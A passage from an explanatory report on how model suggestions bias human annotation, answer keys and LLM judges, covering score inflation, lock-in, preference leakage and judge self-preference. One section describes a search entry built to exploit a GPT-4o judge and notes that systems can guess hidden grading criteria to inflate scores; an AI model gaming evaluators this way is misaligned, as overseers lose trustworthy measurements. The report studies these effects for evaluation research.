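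These participants were students and other non-specialists, and the evidence on experts is thin. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a clinician at the Toronto children's hospital who collected and labelled data for a model of a kidney condition. During a silent trial, in which the model's output did not inform care, the clinician began to predict that output. Over three years, the share of the clinician's patients sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%. The hospital presents this as a possible benefit. The evidence is a single case, but it suggests that hiding predictions from medical staff may not keep the model from influencing someone who also prepares its data.

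Experts' unassisted judgment can also change without moving toward the model's view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. In colonoscopies without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. This looks like a loss of skill or attention, although the study was not randomised and the patients may have differed between the two periods. An annotation team that switched off suggestions to collect independent labels could face the same problem.

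### Many people who learn from one model

In the equations above, people receive no new evidence after the first round. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a group that keeps gathering evidence and can still settle on a false belief.

Each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with some random error, and reports an estimate and a level of confidence to the model. The model pools the reports and sends the result back. People treat it as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same measurements twice. The model then learns from their inflated confidence. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the model gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's. Every trip from people to model and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If

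$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

this confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the random errors in the early ones become permanent. Qiu and colleagues proved that above this threshold the group never converges to the true value, and that at or below it the group always does. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

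The theorem does not establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and the error could be small. The theorem also assumes that people mistake the model for an independent source. Annotators who knew the model had learned from their own labels could give its agreement less weight, but an interface that shows only a suggestion does not remind them of this.

The paper's simulation used language models in place of people. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", another copy with access to all of their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. Because the same model filled every role and received no new facts, its own leanings could have produced much of the convergence.

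Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 real conversations from a site that gave free access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. Over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. An analysis of the most active users pointed to a decline on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, since something else could have changed on the same dates. The evidence about annotators is also indirect, because users choose their own subjects, and a narrower choice doesn't show that anyone would label a given item differently.

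### How minority readings disappear

Suppose annotators label the tone of the message "Fine, do what you want." Working alone, 60% call it annoyed, 30% resigned and 10% sincere. If they all see the suggestion "annoyed", and half of those who would have chosen another label approve it, the shares become 80%, 15% and 5%. The chance that two annotators disagree drops from 54% to 34%, and the chance that a panel of five includes anyone who reads the message as sincere drops from 41% to 23%. Schroeder and colleagues saw the same kind of convergence when their annotators all saw GPT-4's themes.

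If the next model always outputs the most likely label, it loses the minority readings at once. If it samples its answers, it learns the narrower 80–15–5 split, and the narrowing stops there as long as annotators' own readings stay fixed. But if a tenth of those who hold a minority reading give it up each round, after ten rounds only 14% of annotators would choose anything but "annoyed" on their own, and only 7% of the assisted labels would differ from the suggestion.

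The damage comes from showing every annotator the same answer. If the model instead drew each annotator's suggestion separately from the original 60–30–10 split, the average shares would not change, although individual annotators would still follow suggestions they disagreed with.

### Choosing among a model's outputs

People can also narrow a model's range without changing their minds, by choosing which of its outputs it learns from. Image generators often offer four pictures and let the user keep one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the next model trains only on the pictures people keep.

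They assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to several options, with one fixed reward r(x) for each output x. If users choose from a very large number of options, a round of retraining changes the probability of an output to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

This is the same update as in preference training, and t rounds have the same effect as one run with a penalty β of 1/t. Suppose people prefer one style of picture to another 62% of the time, and the first model produces both equally often. The preferred style will then make up 92% of the output after five rounds and 99% after ten.

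Ferbach and colleagues proved that, with two or more options per choice, the reward rises to the highest level the first model could reach and its variation falls to zero. Variety remains only among outputs that people like equally well. The proof assumes a bounded reward, a model that reproduces its training data exactly, and no other data. Adding original data in every round keeps the model close to where it started while still raising the reward, but their guarantee applies only if the selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of options (less than a quarter when choosing among four pictures).

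In their experiments, a classifier made the choices. When it favoured pictures of aeroplanes, the generator produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When it favoured pictures it could classify confidently, some of the ten classes still crowded out others, although the reward was not tied to any class. Mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly balanced. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data was not enough when some of the choices were malicious.

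These results apply better to annotators who pick among drafts than to annotators who rewrite them, since a rewritten draft can contain something the model would never have produced. The single reward is also a strong assumption, because real annotators have different tastes. *The Alignment Game* (2025) considers two curators who disagree and proves that repeated selection of this kind can't simultaneously keep a full range of content where they disagree, give them equal influence, and make the result independent of the first model.

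### How varied are models' answers?

A suggestion from another company's model may not restore variety if models already give much the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with identical texts scoring 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

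Random pairs of answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1–0.2, but answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they should be more alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using answers from the original study, they found that pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a setting intended to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

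Counting how often an idea appears avoids having to interpret similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so only human answers to the same request could show whether the models draw on a narrower range of ideas than people do. The researchers tried to collect such answers from crowd workers but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

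### Noise and real disagreement

When labels become less varied, some of what is lost is error. Annotators misread items and click the wrong button, and labels with fewer such slips are better training data. In the faces experiment, noise allowed a small bias to grow. Glickman and Sharot trained the same classifier on three sets of labels, each with a bias of 3 points toward "more sad". Trained on otherwise accurate labels, the classifier also had a bias of 3 points. Trained on people's actual answers, which were 63% accurate, it had a bias of 15 points. Trained on otherwise random labels, it classified every set of faces as sad. Suggestions that made labels more consistent without adding bias could therefore leave the next model less biased.

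A model's suggested score shrinks every difference between annotators' scores by the same proportion, whatever its cause. If the model suggests 60 and annotators move 80% of the way toward it (a pull of 0.8), two annotators who would have given 40 and 70 give 56 and 62. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6, whether one of them misread the reply or the two value different things.

Much disagreement seems to come from the items themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from 13 language models with those of human coders. When a text divided the coders, the models agreed with them much less and disagreed more with one another, which suggests that the text or the instructions were ambiguous. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which researchers argue that reducing such answers to a majority label discards meaningful information,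 and train models on the full spread of answers instead.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments on each of 1,250 answers or pairs of answers. The scores of reward models and judge models followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed. If annotators are shown such scores as suggestions, the suggestions are least reliable on the items where annotators have most reason to differ.

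Asking annotators to label the same item twice helps separate noise from real disagreement. Someone who labels a message "annoyed" one week and "sincere" the next is adding noise, which averaging repeated answers reduces. If two people each repeat their own answer but differ from each other, they really disagree. Annotators need to label the item both times without seeing the model's suggestions, because someone who approves the same suggestion twice will look perfectly consistent.

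## Scoring a model against an answer key it helped to write

Developers often train a model on some of their annotators' labels and use others as the answer key for testing it. If the annotators saw the model's suggestions while they wrote the key, the key contains some of the model's errors, and the model scores higher when it repeats them.

Let A be the share of items on which the model agrees with independent labels, and q the carry-through rate. If annotators keep every suggestion they would have chosen anyway, the model's score on the assisted key is

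$$A + (1-A)\,q$$

Suppose a model agrees with independent labels on 80 of 100 items. If half of its other 20 suggestions end up in the answer key, it scores 90%. The score inflation is (1 − A)q, or 10 points here, where A is the model's agreement with the independent labels and q is the share of its other suggestions that end up in the key. At the same q, weaker models gain more because they make more errors. A model with 60% agreement would score 80%, and one with 95% would score 97.5%. GPT-4's higher F1 on the assisted labels in the vaccination study was score inflation in this sense.

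### How an assisted key can reverse a ranking

Suppose a rival model agrees with independent labels on 85 of the same 100 items, 5 more than the first model. On the 20 items where the first model errs, the rival gives the same wrong answer on 8, the right answer on 9 and a different wrong answer on 3. At q = 0.5, the key contains the first model's error on half of the items in each of these three groups.

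| Rival's answers | Items | Marks on independent key | Marks on assisted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer as the first model | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Right where the first model errs | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Wrong in another way | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Items the first model gets right | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 84.5 |

The rival drops to 84.5% while the first model rises to 90%, so the better model now appears 5.5 points worse. Any q above about 0.24 reverses the order. The rival loses marks because it corrects more of the first model's errors (9) than it shares (8). If it had shared 12 and corrected 5, the assisted key would have raised its score.

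*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers that a language model wrote and no person verified. The paper argues that systematic errors in these answers "affect all models equally" and so don't distort rankings, which holds only if every model is equally likely to repeat the errors. The developers checked for such errors by looking for questions on which small models outscored leading ones, a sign that the small models were repeating a false reference answer. They found this on fewer than 0.1% of questions and treat the figure as an upper bound on systematic errors in the key. But the check misses any error that the leading models share with the key, and leading models from different companies share many errors.

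*CausalVerify* (2026), a test of causal analysis, includes 23 reference records that Claude-family agents produced under the researchers' rulings. Because two of the tested models were also Claude models, the paper gives no ranking on the parts that use these records. GPT-4o had worded some of the other tasks, so the researchers checked whether this helped it. GPT-4o was correct on 62.9% of the tasks it had worded and 60.0% of the rest, while the other six models were correct on 51.2% and 46.1%. The difference was larger for the other models, so GPT-4o's own wording gave it no visible advantage.

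Writing an answer key without a model's help takes more work. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used reference answers drafted by experts who had at least five years' experience and no ties to the developers whose models were being tested. At least two other experts reviewed each answer. The drafters also avoided bullet points and headings, which are typical of model output, so that the key would not favour a model's style.

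### Two parsers and three answer keys

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) appear to have been the first to measure this kind of inflation systematically, in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. They studied parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. A parser identifies each word's head (the word it depends on) and the relation between the two. In "you need help", "help" depends on "need" as its object. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which the parser gets both right.

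Five trained students annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The researchers randomly assigned the students' roles for each sentence. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, a second corrected that annotation, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The students making corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation. They also had to act on a mark beside every word, so they couldn't approve a word's annotation by overlooking it. The three corrected versions gave the researchers three answer keys for the same sentences.

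| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people alone | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers score almost the same on the human-made key. On each of the other two, whichever parser supplied the draft leads by 3.5 to 4.3 points, so a researcher with only one of those two keys would choose the parser that had helped to make it.

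Scoring each parser against the key it helped to write, instead of the human-made key, removed 39% of Turbo's apparent errors and 32% of RBG's. These figures estimate q in the formula, and are slightly low if the students also changed some words on which the parser and the human-made key agreed. Berzak and colleagues expected the students' months of experience and group discussions of difficult cases to weaken the effect.

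Each parser also scored higher on the key made from the other's output, by an average of 2.5 points. An assisted key can therefore raise the score of a model that didn't help to write it, if that model and the one that did give the same answers.

To find out which key was better, the researchers asked the fifth student to rank the alternatives wherever the keys differed, without saying where each came from. The human-made key's choice ranked higher in 58–64% of disputes about heads and relations. That share rose to 78–81% when a student had approved a choice that only one parser made. When both parsers had made the same choice, it fell to 52% for relations and 58% for heads, and only the figure for heads differed significantly from an even split.

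Berzak and colleagues take this last result as a sign that the parsers' shared choices are about as good as a person's. If they are right, part of the 2.5-point gain comes from correcting errors in the human-made key that both parsers avoided. They suggest that annotators review the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch, which would save time with little loss of quality.

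The even split could also mean that the judges couldn't recognise the parsers' shared mistakes. Both parsers had learned from the same annotated sentences, and an error that both picked up there may look right to people too. The shared choices may still have done harm, since judges preferred the human label in about 214 of the 415 disputes over relations. Even if both labels are defensible, a key that always uses the parsers' label penalises any parser that chooses the other one. A second judge for each dispute would have helped to separate these explanations. If the two judges consistently preferred the same labels, the differences in quality would be real. Otherwise, the cases would be ambiguous or the judges would be guessing.

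In a separate experiment on newspaper text, the students measured how well people agree without any program's help. After review, two independent annotations agreed on the part of speech of 95.65% of words. For more than a decade, automatic taggers had scored over 97% on the standard answer key for such text, so they matched the key better than these students matched each other. The taggers had learned the key's conventions from similar sentences, but people had also made the key by correcting a tagger's output, which could have raised later taggers' scores.

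### Four ways of judging search results

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares search systems each year. Teams submit ranked lists of passages for a set of queries, and NIST's assessors grade the passages for relevance. In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared four ways of producing these grades, using 77 entries from 19 teams. In one, a tool called UMBRELA used GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3 without human involvement. In another, assessors graded passages without the model. In a third, assessors graded only the passages that the model had not rejected, without seeing its grades.

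In the remaining condition, the assessors also saw the model's grades and could change any of them. They received the passages in groups, with a note explaining, for example, that these were all the passages the model had graded highly relevant.

The researchers then ranked the entries twice, once by the assessors' grades and once by the model's. They scored each entry on its first 20 results, with more credit for relevant passages near the top. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

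| Assessors' condition | Topics | τ with the model's ranking, averaged over single topics | τ for overall rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model involved | 27 | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| Model removed passages, grades hidden | 29 | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| Model removed passages, grades shown | 30 | 0.718 | 0.867 |

On single topics, the two keys differed on which of two entries was better in about 22% of cases when assessors worked alone and 14% when they saw the model's grades. The filter may explain part of this gap, because passages the model rejected count as irrelevant in both keys. The difference between 0.616 and 0.718 is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the grades. But each condition used different topics. Also, no topic had two independent assessors, so the normal level of human disagreement is unknown.

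The overall rankings, which average each entry's scores over all topics, show no such effect. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model's grades can replace human ones for ranking systems, and that having people edit them brings no obvious benefit. That is reasonable for the systems in this contest. However, while averaging cancels errors that favour different entries on different topics, it can't cancel an error that favours the same entry every time, as may happen when a system includes the model that grades it.

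Similar rankings can also hide disagreement about individual labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites research on conversational systems in which two methods ranked the systems identically, although agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12 on one measure and no higher than 0.61 on another.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) measures more directly what happens to individual labels. Assessors judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in a system's answer. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its label. With A = 0.56, this rise implies a q of about 0.37, close to the parser results, though here too the two conditions used different topics.

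Some of these changes may have been improvements. Another person re-judged 537 of the disputed cases from scratch. In those from the unassisted condition, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The original assessors had sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. But this was only one judge, and because the judge saw only disputed cases, the result doesn't measure how often GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on a wrong label.

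In 2025 the organisers kept human and model relevance grades separate. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's assessors graded passages for 22 topics and a group of models produced a second set of grades. The same two search entries came first and second under both sets, but the entry ranked fourth by the human grades was eighth by the models'. In a separate task, teams submitted automatic relevance grades, and even the best submissions matched the assessors' grades only 30–34% of the time.

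Models still influenced what the 2025 assessors looked for. Each grade depended on how many parts of a topic a passage covered, and GPT-4.1 had drafted the list of parts, which people reviewed and edited where necessary. To score written answers, several models drafted lists of key facts, and assessors edited them. On the main measure of these answers, a fully automatic process agreed least with the most manual one. Using human relevance grades to choose the source passages improved the agreement. But even the most manual process started from the models' lists of facts, so the comparison can't detect facts that the models omitted and the assessors didn't add.

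### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects that an answer key made by a model can't show that a system is better than that model. In a search test, the best possible ranking puts every document marked relevant in the key ahead of all the others. A system that finds a relevant document missing from the key loses marks, so it scores lower than a system that reproduces the key exactly.

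This ceiling also applies to human-made keys, so Soboroff regards "super-human" scores on such tests as measurement error unless people other than the key's authors have taken the same test, providing a separate standard of comparison. With a model-made key, the ceiling is the model's ability when it made the key, and a better successor will appear worse than the original.

An assisted key has a weaker version of this problem. Suppose the model that agreed with independent labels on 80 of 100 items has a new version that corrects 10 of its 20 errors and repeats the rest. The new version deserves 90%. On the old model's assisted key at q = 0.5, it gains 5 of the 10 repeated errors and loses 5 of the 10 corrections, so it scores 80 + 5 + 5 = 90%. The old version also scores 90% on this key. In general, each corrected error changes the score by

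$$1-2q$$

marks on average. Above q = 0.5, correcting errors lowers the score, and developers who choose versions by this test would keep the worse one.

Despite these arguments, a model-made key can still be useful for scoring weaker systems. Most systems in the 2024 contest may have been well below the ceiling, which would explain why the model's overall rankings matched the assessors' so closely. Soboroff, who also worked on that study, allows an exception when the judging model has information the tested systems lack, for example because its developers trained it on human judgments of the same topics. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raises the same possibility and adds that a judge may be too expensive to use as a search engine. But a system could use an expensive judge to reorder its top few results.

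The ceiling is harder to detect from past results. Dietz and colleagues point out that researchers validate model judges on existing systems, but an evaluation has to identify the best future systems, which may differ considerably.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

A human-written key can also underrate a model that is better than the people who wrote it, and the model's answers can then improve the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. At first, several of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong. When the researchers reviewed them with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and Astra's final score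 was 49 out of 50. Each error left in the key would have lowered that score by 2 percentage points.

These corrections are credible because an expert can check a derivation line by line, regardless of its source. The answers were also numbers or sequences that are hard to guess, so a match with a corrected derivation is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Models had some influence on the physics key, because some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. After the final runs, the researchers also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and they allowed for the choices they had seen in the models' answers. This is fair if any correct choice earns the mark, but a model that later makes a different valid choice could still lose it.

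*HLE-Verified* (2026) is a larger effort to repair an answer key, this one for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It cites an earlier analysis that judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. The project verifies and revises questions and answers, and keeps disputed items in a separate set for others to work on, which avoids forcing decisions the evidence doesn't support.

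### Choosing which disputes to review

Reviewing only one model's disagreements with the answer key can bias a comparison, even when every correction is right. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 items. Model X answers five of these correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the other five, while model Y does the reverse. Each model is right on 80 of the remaining 90 items, so both are 85% accurate. If reviewers check only X's disagreements, they correct the five items X got right, and X then scores 90% against the revised key while Y scores 80%.

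| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Score on the original key | 85% | 85% |
| Score after a review of X's disputes only | 90% | 80% |
| Score after a review of both models' disputes | 85% | 85% |

Reviewers who look only at X's disputes correct the five mistakes that X avoided. The key then has half as many errors, but all of them match X's answers, and X leads by 10 points instead of tying. Reviewing both models' disputes restores the tie, but would still miss any mistake that both models repeat.

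This kind of review can only raise the favoured model's score or leave it unchanged, because nobody re-examines the items already marked correct. If reviewers can see the model's answer and can't check it, they are producing assisted labels again. If a model deserves a score of 80% and reviewers side with it in half of its disputes with the key, its score rises to 90%, as it did when the model's suggestions helped to write the key.

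In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues account for all four problems that Opus 5.5, the second-best model, failed with web access. They found a specific fault on three, and no model solved the fourth. They therefore reviewed more than the leading model's disputes, which makes the comparison between the top two more trustworthy. For the weaker models, they describe only some of the errors.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. In discrepancy analysis, they run a further test only on patients for whom the two results disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives "discrepant testing" as an example of how bias enters a study.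 When a new test has no adequately calibrated reference, it recommends reporting "agreement" instead of using terms that imply accuracy.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, shows how to investigate disputes without this bias. The researchers ran additional tests on disputed samples when they had enough material and published the results, but calculated the panel's performance from the original comparison.

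## Judge models that favour models related to them

Developers often use a judge model to grade another model's answers, and no person reviews the verdicts. If the two models are related, the judge may give higher marks for reasons that have little to do with quality. This can happen when a developer has a strong model write thousands of example answers, trains a smaller student model on them, and then has the same strong model grade the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting score inflation "preference leakage" in their paper *Preference Leakage*.

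Suppose the strong model tends to open with a one-line summary and finish with a bulleted list. The student learns to do the same, and the judge gives it higher scores because its answers resemble those the judge would write. If the developer keeps whichever training recipe scores highest, the next student will use this format more often, whether or not its answers are any better.

### Measuring the leak

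Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. These student models started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training could already have included another model's output. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students' answers against each other on questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

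Let w_ij be the share of comparisons that model i's student wins when model j is the judge, and let a_i be that student's average win rate under the two judges. The leakage score for a pair of models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. GPT-4o's rate is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. By the same calculation, Gemini's rate for its own student is 16.9% above that student's average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the percentage-point difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 here.

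This pair of Mistral students scored 23.6% on average over both tests. The researchers then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge (such as GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo judging) | 8.9% |
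| A more distant relative (such as GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging) | 2.8% |

In the second row, a Mistral student wrote the training data for another Mistral student, and nearly all of the effect remained after this extra step. A developer who checks only the immediate source of the training data could therefore miss the connection to the judge.

The effect did not appear in every pair of judges. GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, while Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%. The formula only compares the two judges with each other, so a score near zero doesn't show that both are fair; they would score zero if both overrated the same student by the same amount. A high score could come from one very biased judge and one fair one. To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions.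 Measured against their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

The score also depends on how the student learns. The 23.6% score was for students trained to imitate the strong model's answers. Students trained on the strong model's choices of the better of two answers scored 5.2%, and untrained students shown four example answers in their prompts scored −2.7%. A choice between two answers probably conveys much less of a model's style than a full answer does. This is mildly reassuring for the preference training described earlier, but the experiment covered only one round.

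The researchers replaced between 30% and 90% of the strong model's answers in the training data with text by people or by various other models. The score fell in proportion to the share replaced, and there was no clear level of remaining answers below which the effect disappeared.

### What the judge responds to

When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance or worse, with accuracies between 30% and 53%. But the students' answers differed enough that BERT, a much smaller language model the researchers trained for the task, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 33%.

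Much of the effect seems to come from style. Another model rewrote the answers without changing their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, neutralising the style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and changing only the wording made almost no difference. The effect was smallest on mathematics questions, where a judge has a definite answer to check, and larger on writing and programming.

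The evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT output an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which uses human votes. Three models is a small sample, and the many other differences between the two leaderboards could explain the gap.

Li and colleagues also tested remedies on comparisons that people had already judged and in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured bias as the percentage of cases where the judge picked the student's answer when people preferred the other one, minus the percentage where it picked the other answer when people preferred the student's. Without any remedy, the bias was 17.8 points. Warning the judge to be impartial left it at 18.3, paraphrasing at 18.7, and asking for step-by-step reasoning at 15.6. Applying one fixed correction to all of the judge's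 verdicts raised it to 20.7. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from estimating the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and correcting each verdict accordingly. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Search systems that use the judge's own labels

A search system can benefit from the judge without learning from it. Many search engines finish with a re-ranker, a model that scores the passages found and moves the best to the top. A judge that grades passages for relevance does almost the same job, so a developer can use it as the re-ranker.

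Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated everyone doing this by re-sorting each entry in the 2024 TREC search contest by the grades of UMBRELA, the GPT-4o judge used there. They then scored the new lists twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the human assessors'.

Twelve entries now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades, which would leave almost no room for improvement. The same entries scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the assessors' grades. The two sets of grades also ranked the entries less similarly, as measured by Kendall's τ.

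| Entries compared | τ before re-ranking | τ after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs that the two sets of grades ordered differently rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five after re-ranking, τ was −0.40, which means the two sets disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. But the table also shows that UMBRELA and the assessors already disagreed a good deal about the best entries before re-ranking. Sorting every list by the same grades also makes the entries more alike and so harder to order consistently, especially with so few human-graded topics. Some of the fall in agreement would therefore probably have happened with an unbiased judge, though the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 is harder to explain this way.

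Re-ranking also improved the search results, with the assessors consistently grading the re-sorted lists above the originals. Clarke's team had entered such a system in the contest itself, using a language model to re-rank the organisers' baseline, which rose from ninth place to fourth by the assessors' grades. A developer thus has a good reason to build a judge into a search system, but doing so makes that judge's score for the system unreliable, and only human grades can show how much of a higher score is a real gain.

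The team designed another entry to exploit the judge by collecting passages from 15 preliminary searches and having GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt that was not UMBRELA's. UMBRELA ranked this entry fifth and the assessors ranked it 28th, so a developer can inflate a score without knowing the judge's exact instructions.

Developers can also do this by accident. Dietz and colleagues describe teams that never use the judge directly but train on data it labelled, or borrow a method from the same source. They also warn of a longer loop, in which search systems learn from a judge's labels and the next judge learns from those systems' output. They suggest detecting this loop by measuring performance on a fixed set of human-labelled items after every round.

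Some tests rely on information that only the human graders have, such as a list of facts a good answer should contain, but this secrecy offers limited protection. If a language model can guess the list, a system can include those facts and score well even if its developers never see the list. Dietz and colleagues propose testing for this by having a model guess the secret information and checking how the systems' ranking changes when the guess replaces it.

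### Rankers and judges with similar tastes

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether model judges favour model-based rankers in general. For queries from two older TREC contests, they took the first 100 passages from a keyword search and re-ranked them with seven language-model rankers. As a reference, they sorted the passages by the human assessors' labels.

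This reference list scored 0.892 under the human labels for 2019, and the best model-based ranker scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the reference list scored 0.864 and all seven model-based rankers scored higher, up to 0.947. Balog and colleagues interpret this as a clear and substantial bias toward rankers built on language models.

The researchers' own figures suggest a more modest conclusion, because the plain keyword search, which uses no language model, rose from 0.506 to 0.712 under the Gemini judge, slightly more than the best model-based ranker gained. Gemini's labels raised the scores of everything except the reference list, which had an advantage under the human labels because the researchers had used them to sort it. Another group of assessors would probably have given that list a lower score too. The experiment shows that Gemini and the assessors disagree about relevance,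 but it can't separate a preference for model-based rankers from ordinary disagreement.

The 2020 data contain a hint of a narrower effect. Two rankers built on other models scored slightly higher than the one built on Gemini under the assessors' labels, but the three larger Gemini judges all put the Gemini ranker first. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded human-written passages about the same or slightly lower after Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote them. Style may matter less when a judge decides whether a passage answers a query than when it decides which of two chatbot replies is better.

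Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, turned eight re-rankers from three families into judges and had each one score all eight. Each judge tended to rate itself highest, followed by others in its family. A judge's preference for itself is almost guaranteed if it counts every passage above a certain score as relevant, because those passages are already at the top of its own list.

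Judges from two of the families, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, rated each other's re-rankers second-best after their own. They gave much lower scores to Rank1, a family that writes out its reasoning before deciding, and sometimes scored it close to plain keyword search. The human labels may also underrate Rank1, because passages that assessors haven't graded earn no credit. In 2019–2021, assessors had graded 76–85% of the top-ten passages from Rank1's smallest version, compared with at least 95% for the smaller RankLLaMA model.

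These biased judges often did well on the usual measures. In roughly 40–50% of comparisons, they matched or beat UMBRELA at reproducing the assessors' labels or ranking of the contest entries. A judge can therefore agree closely with people overall and still strongly favour models related to it.

### Is it bias, or is the output better?

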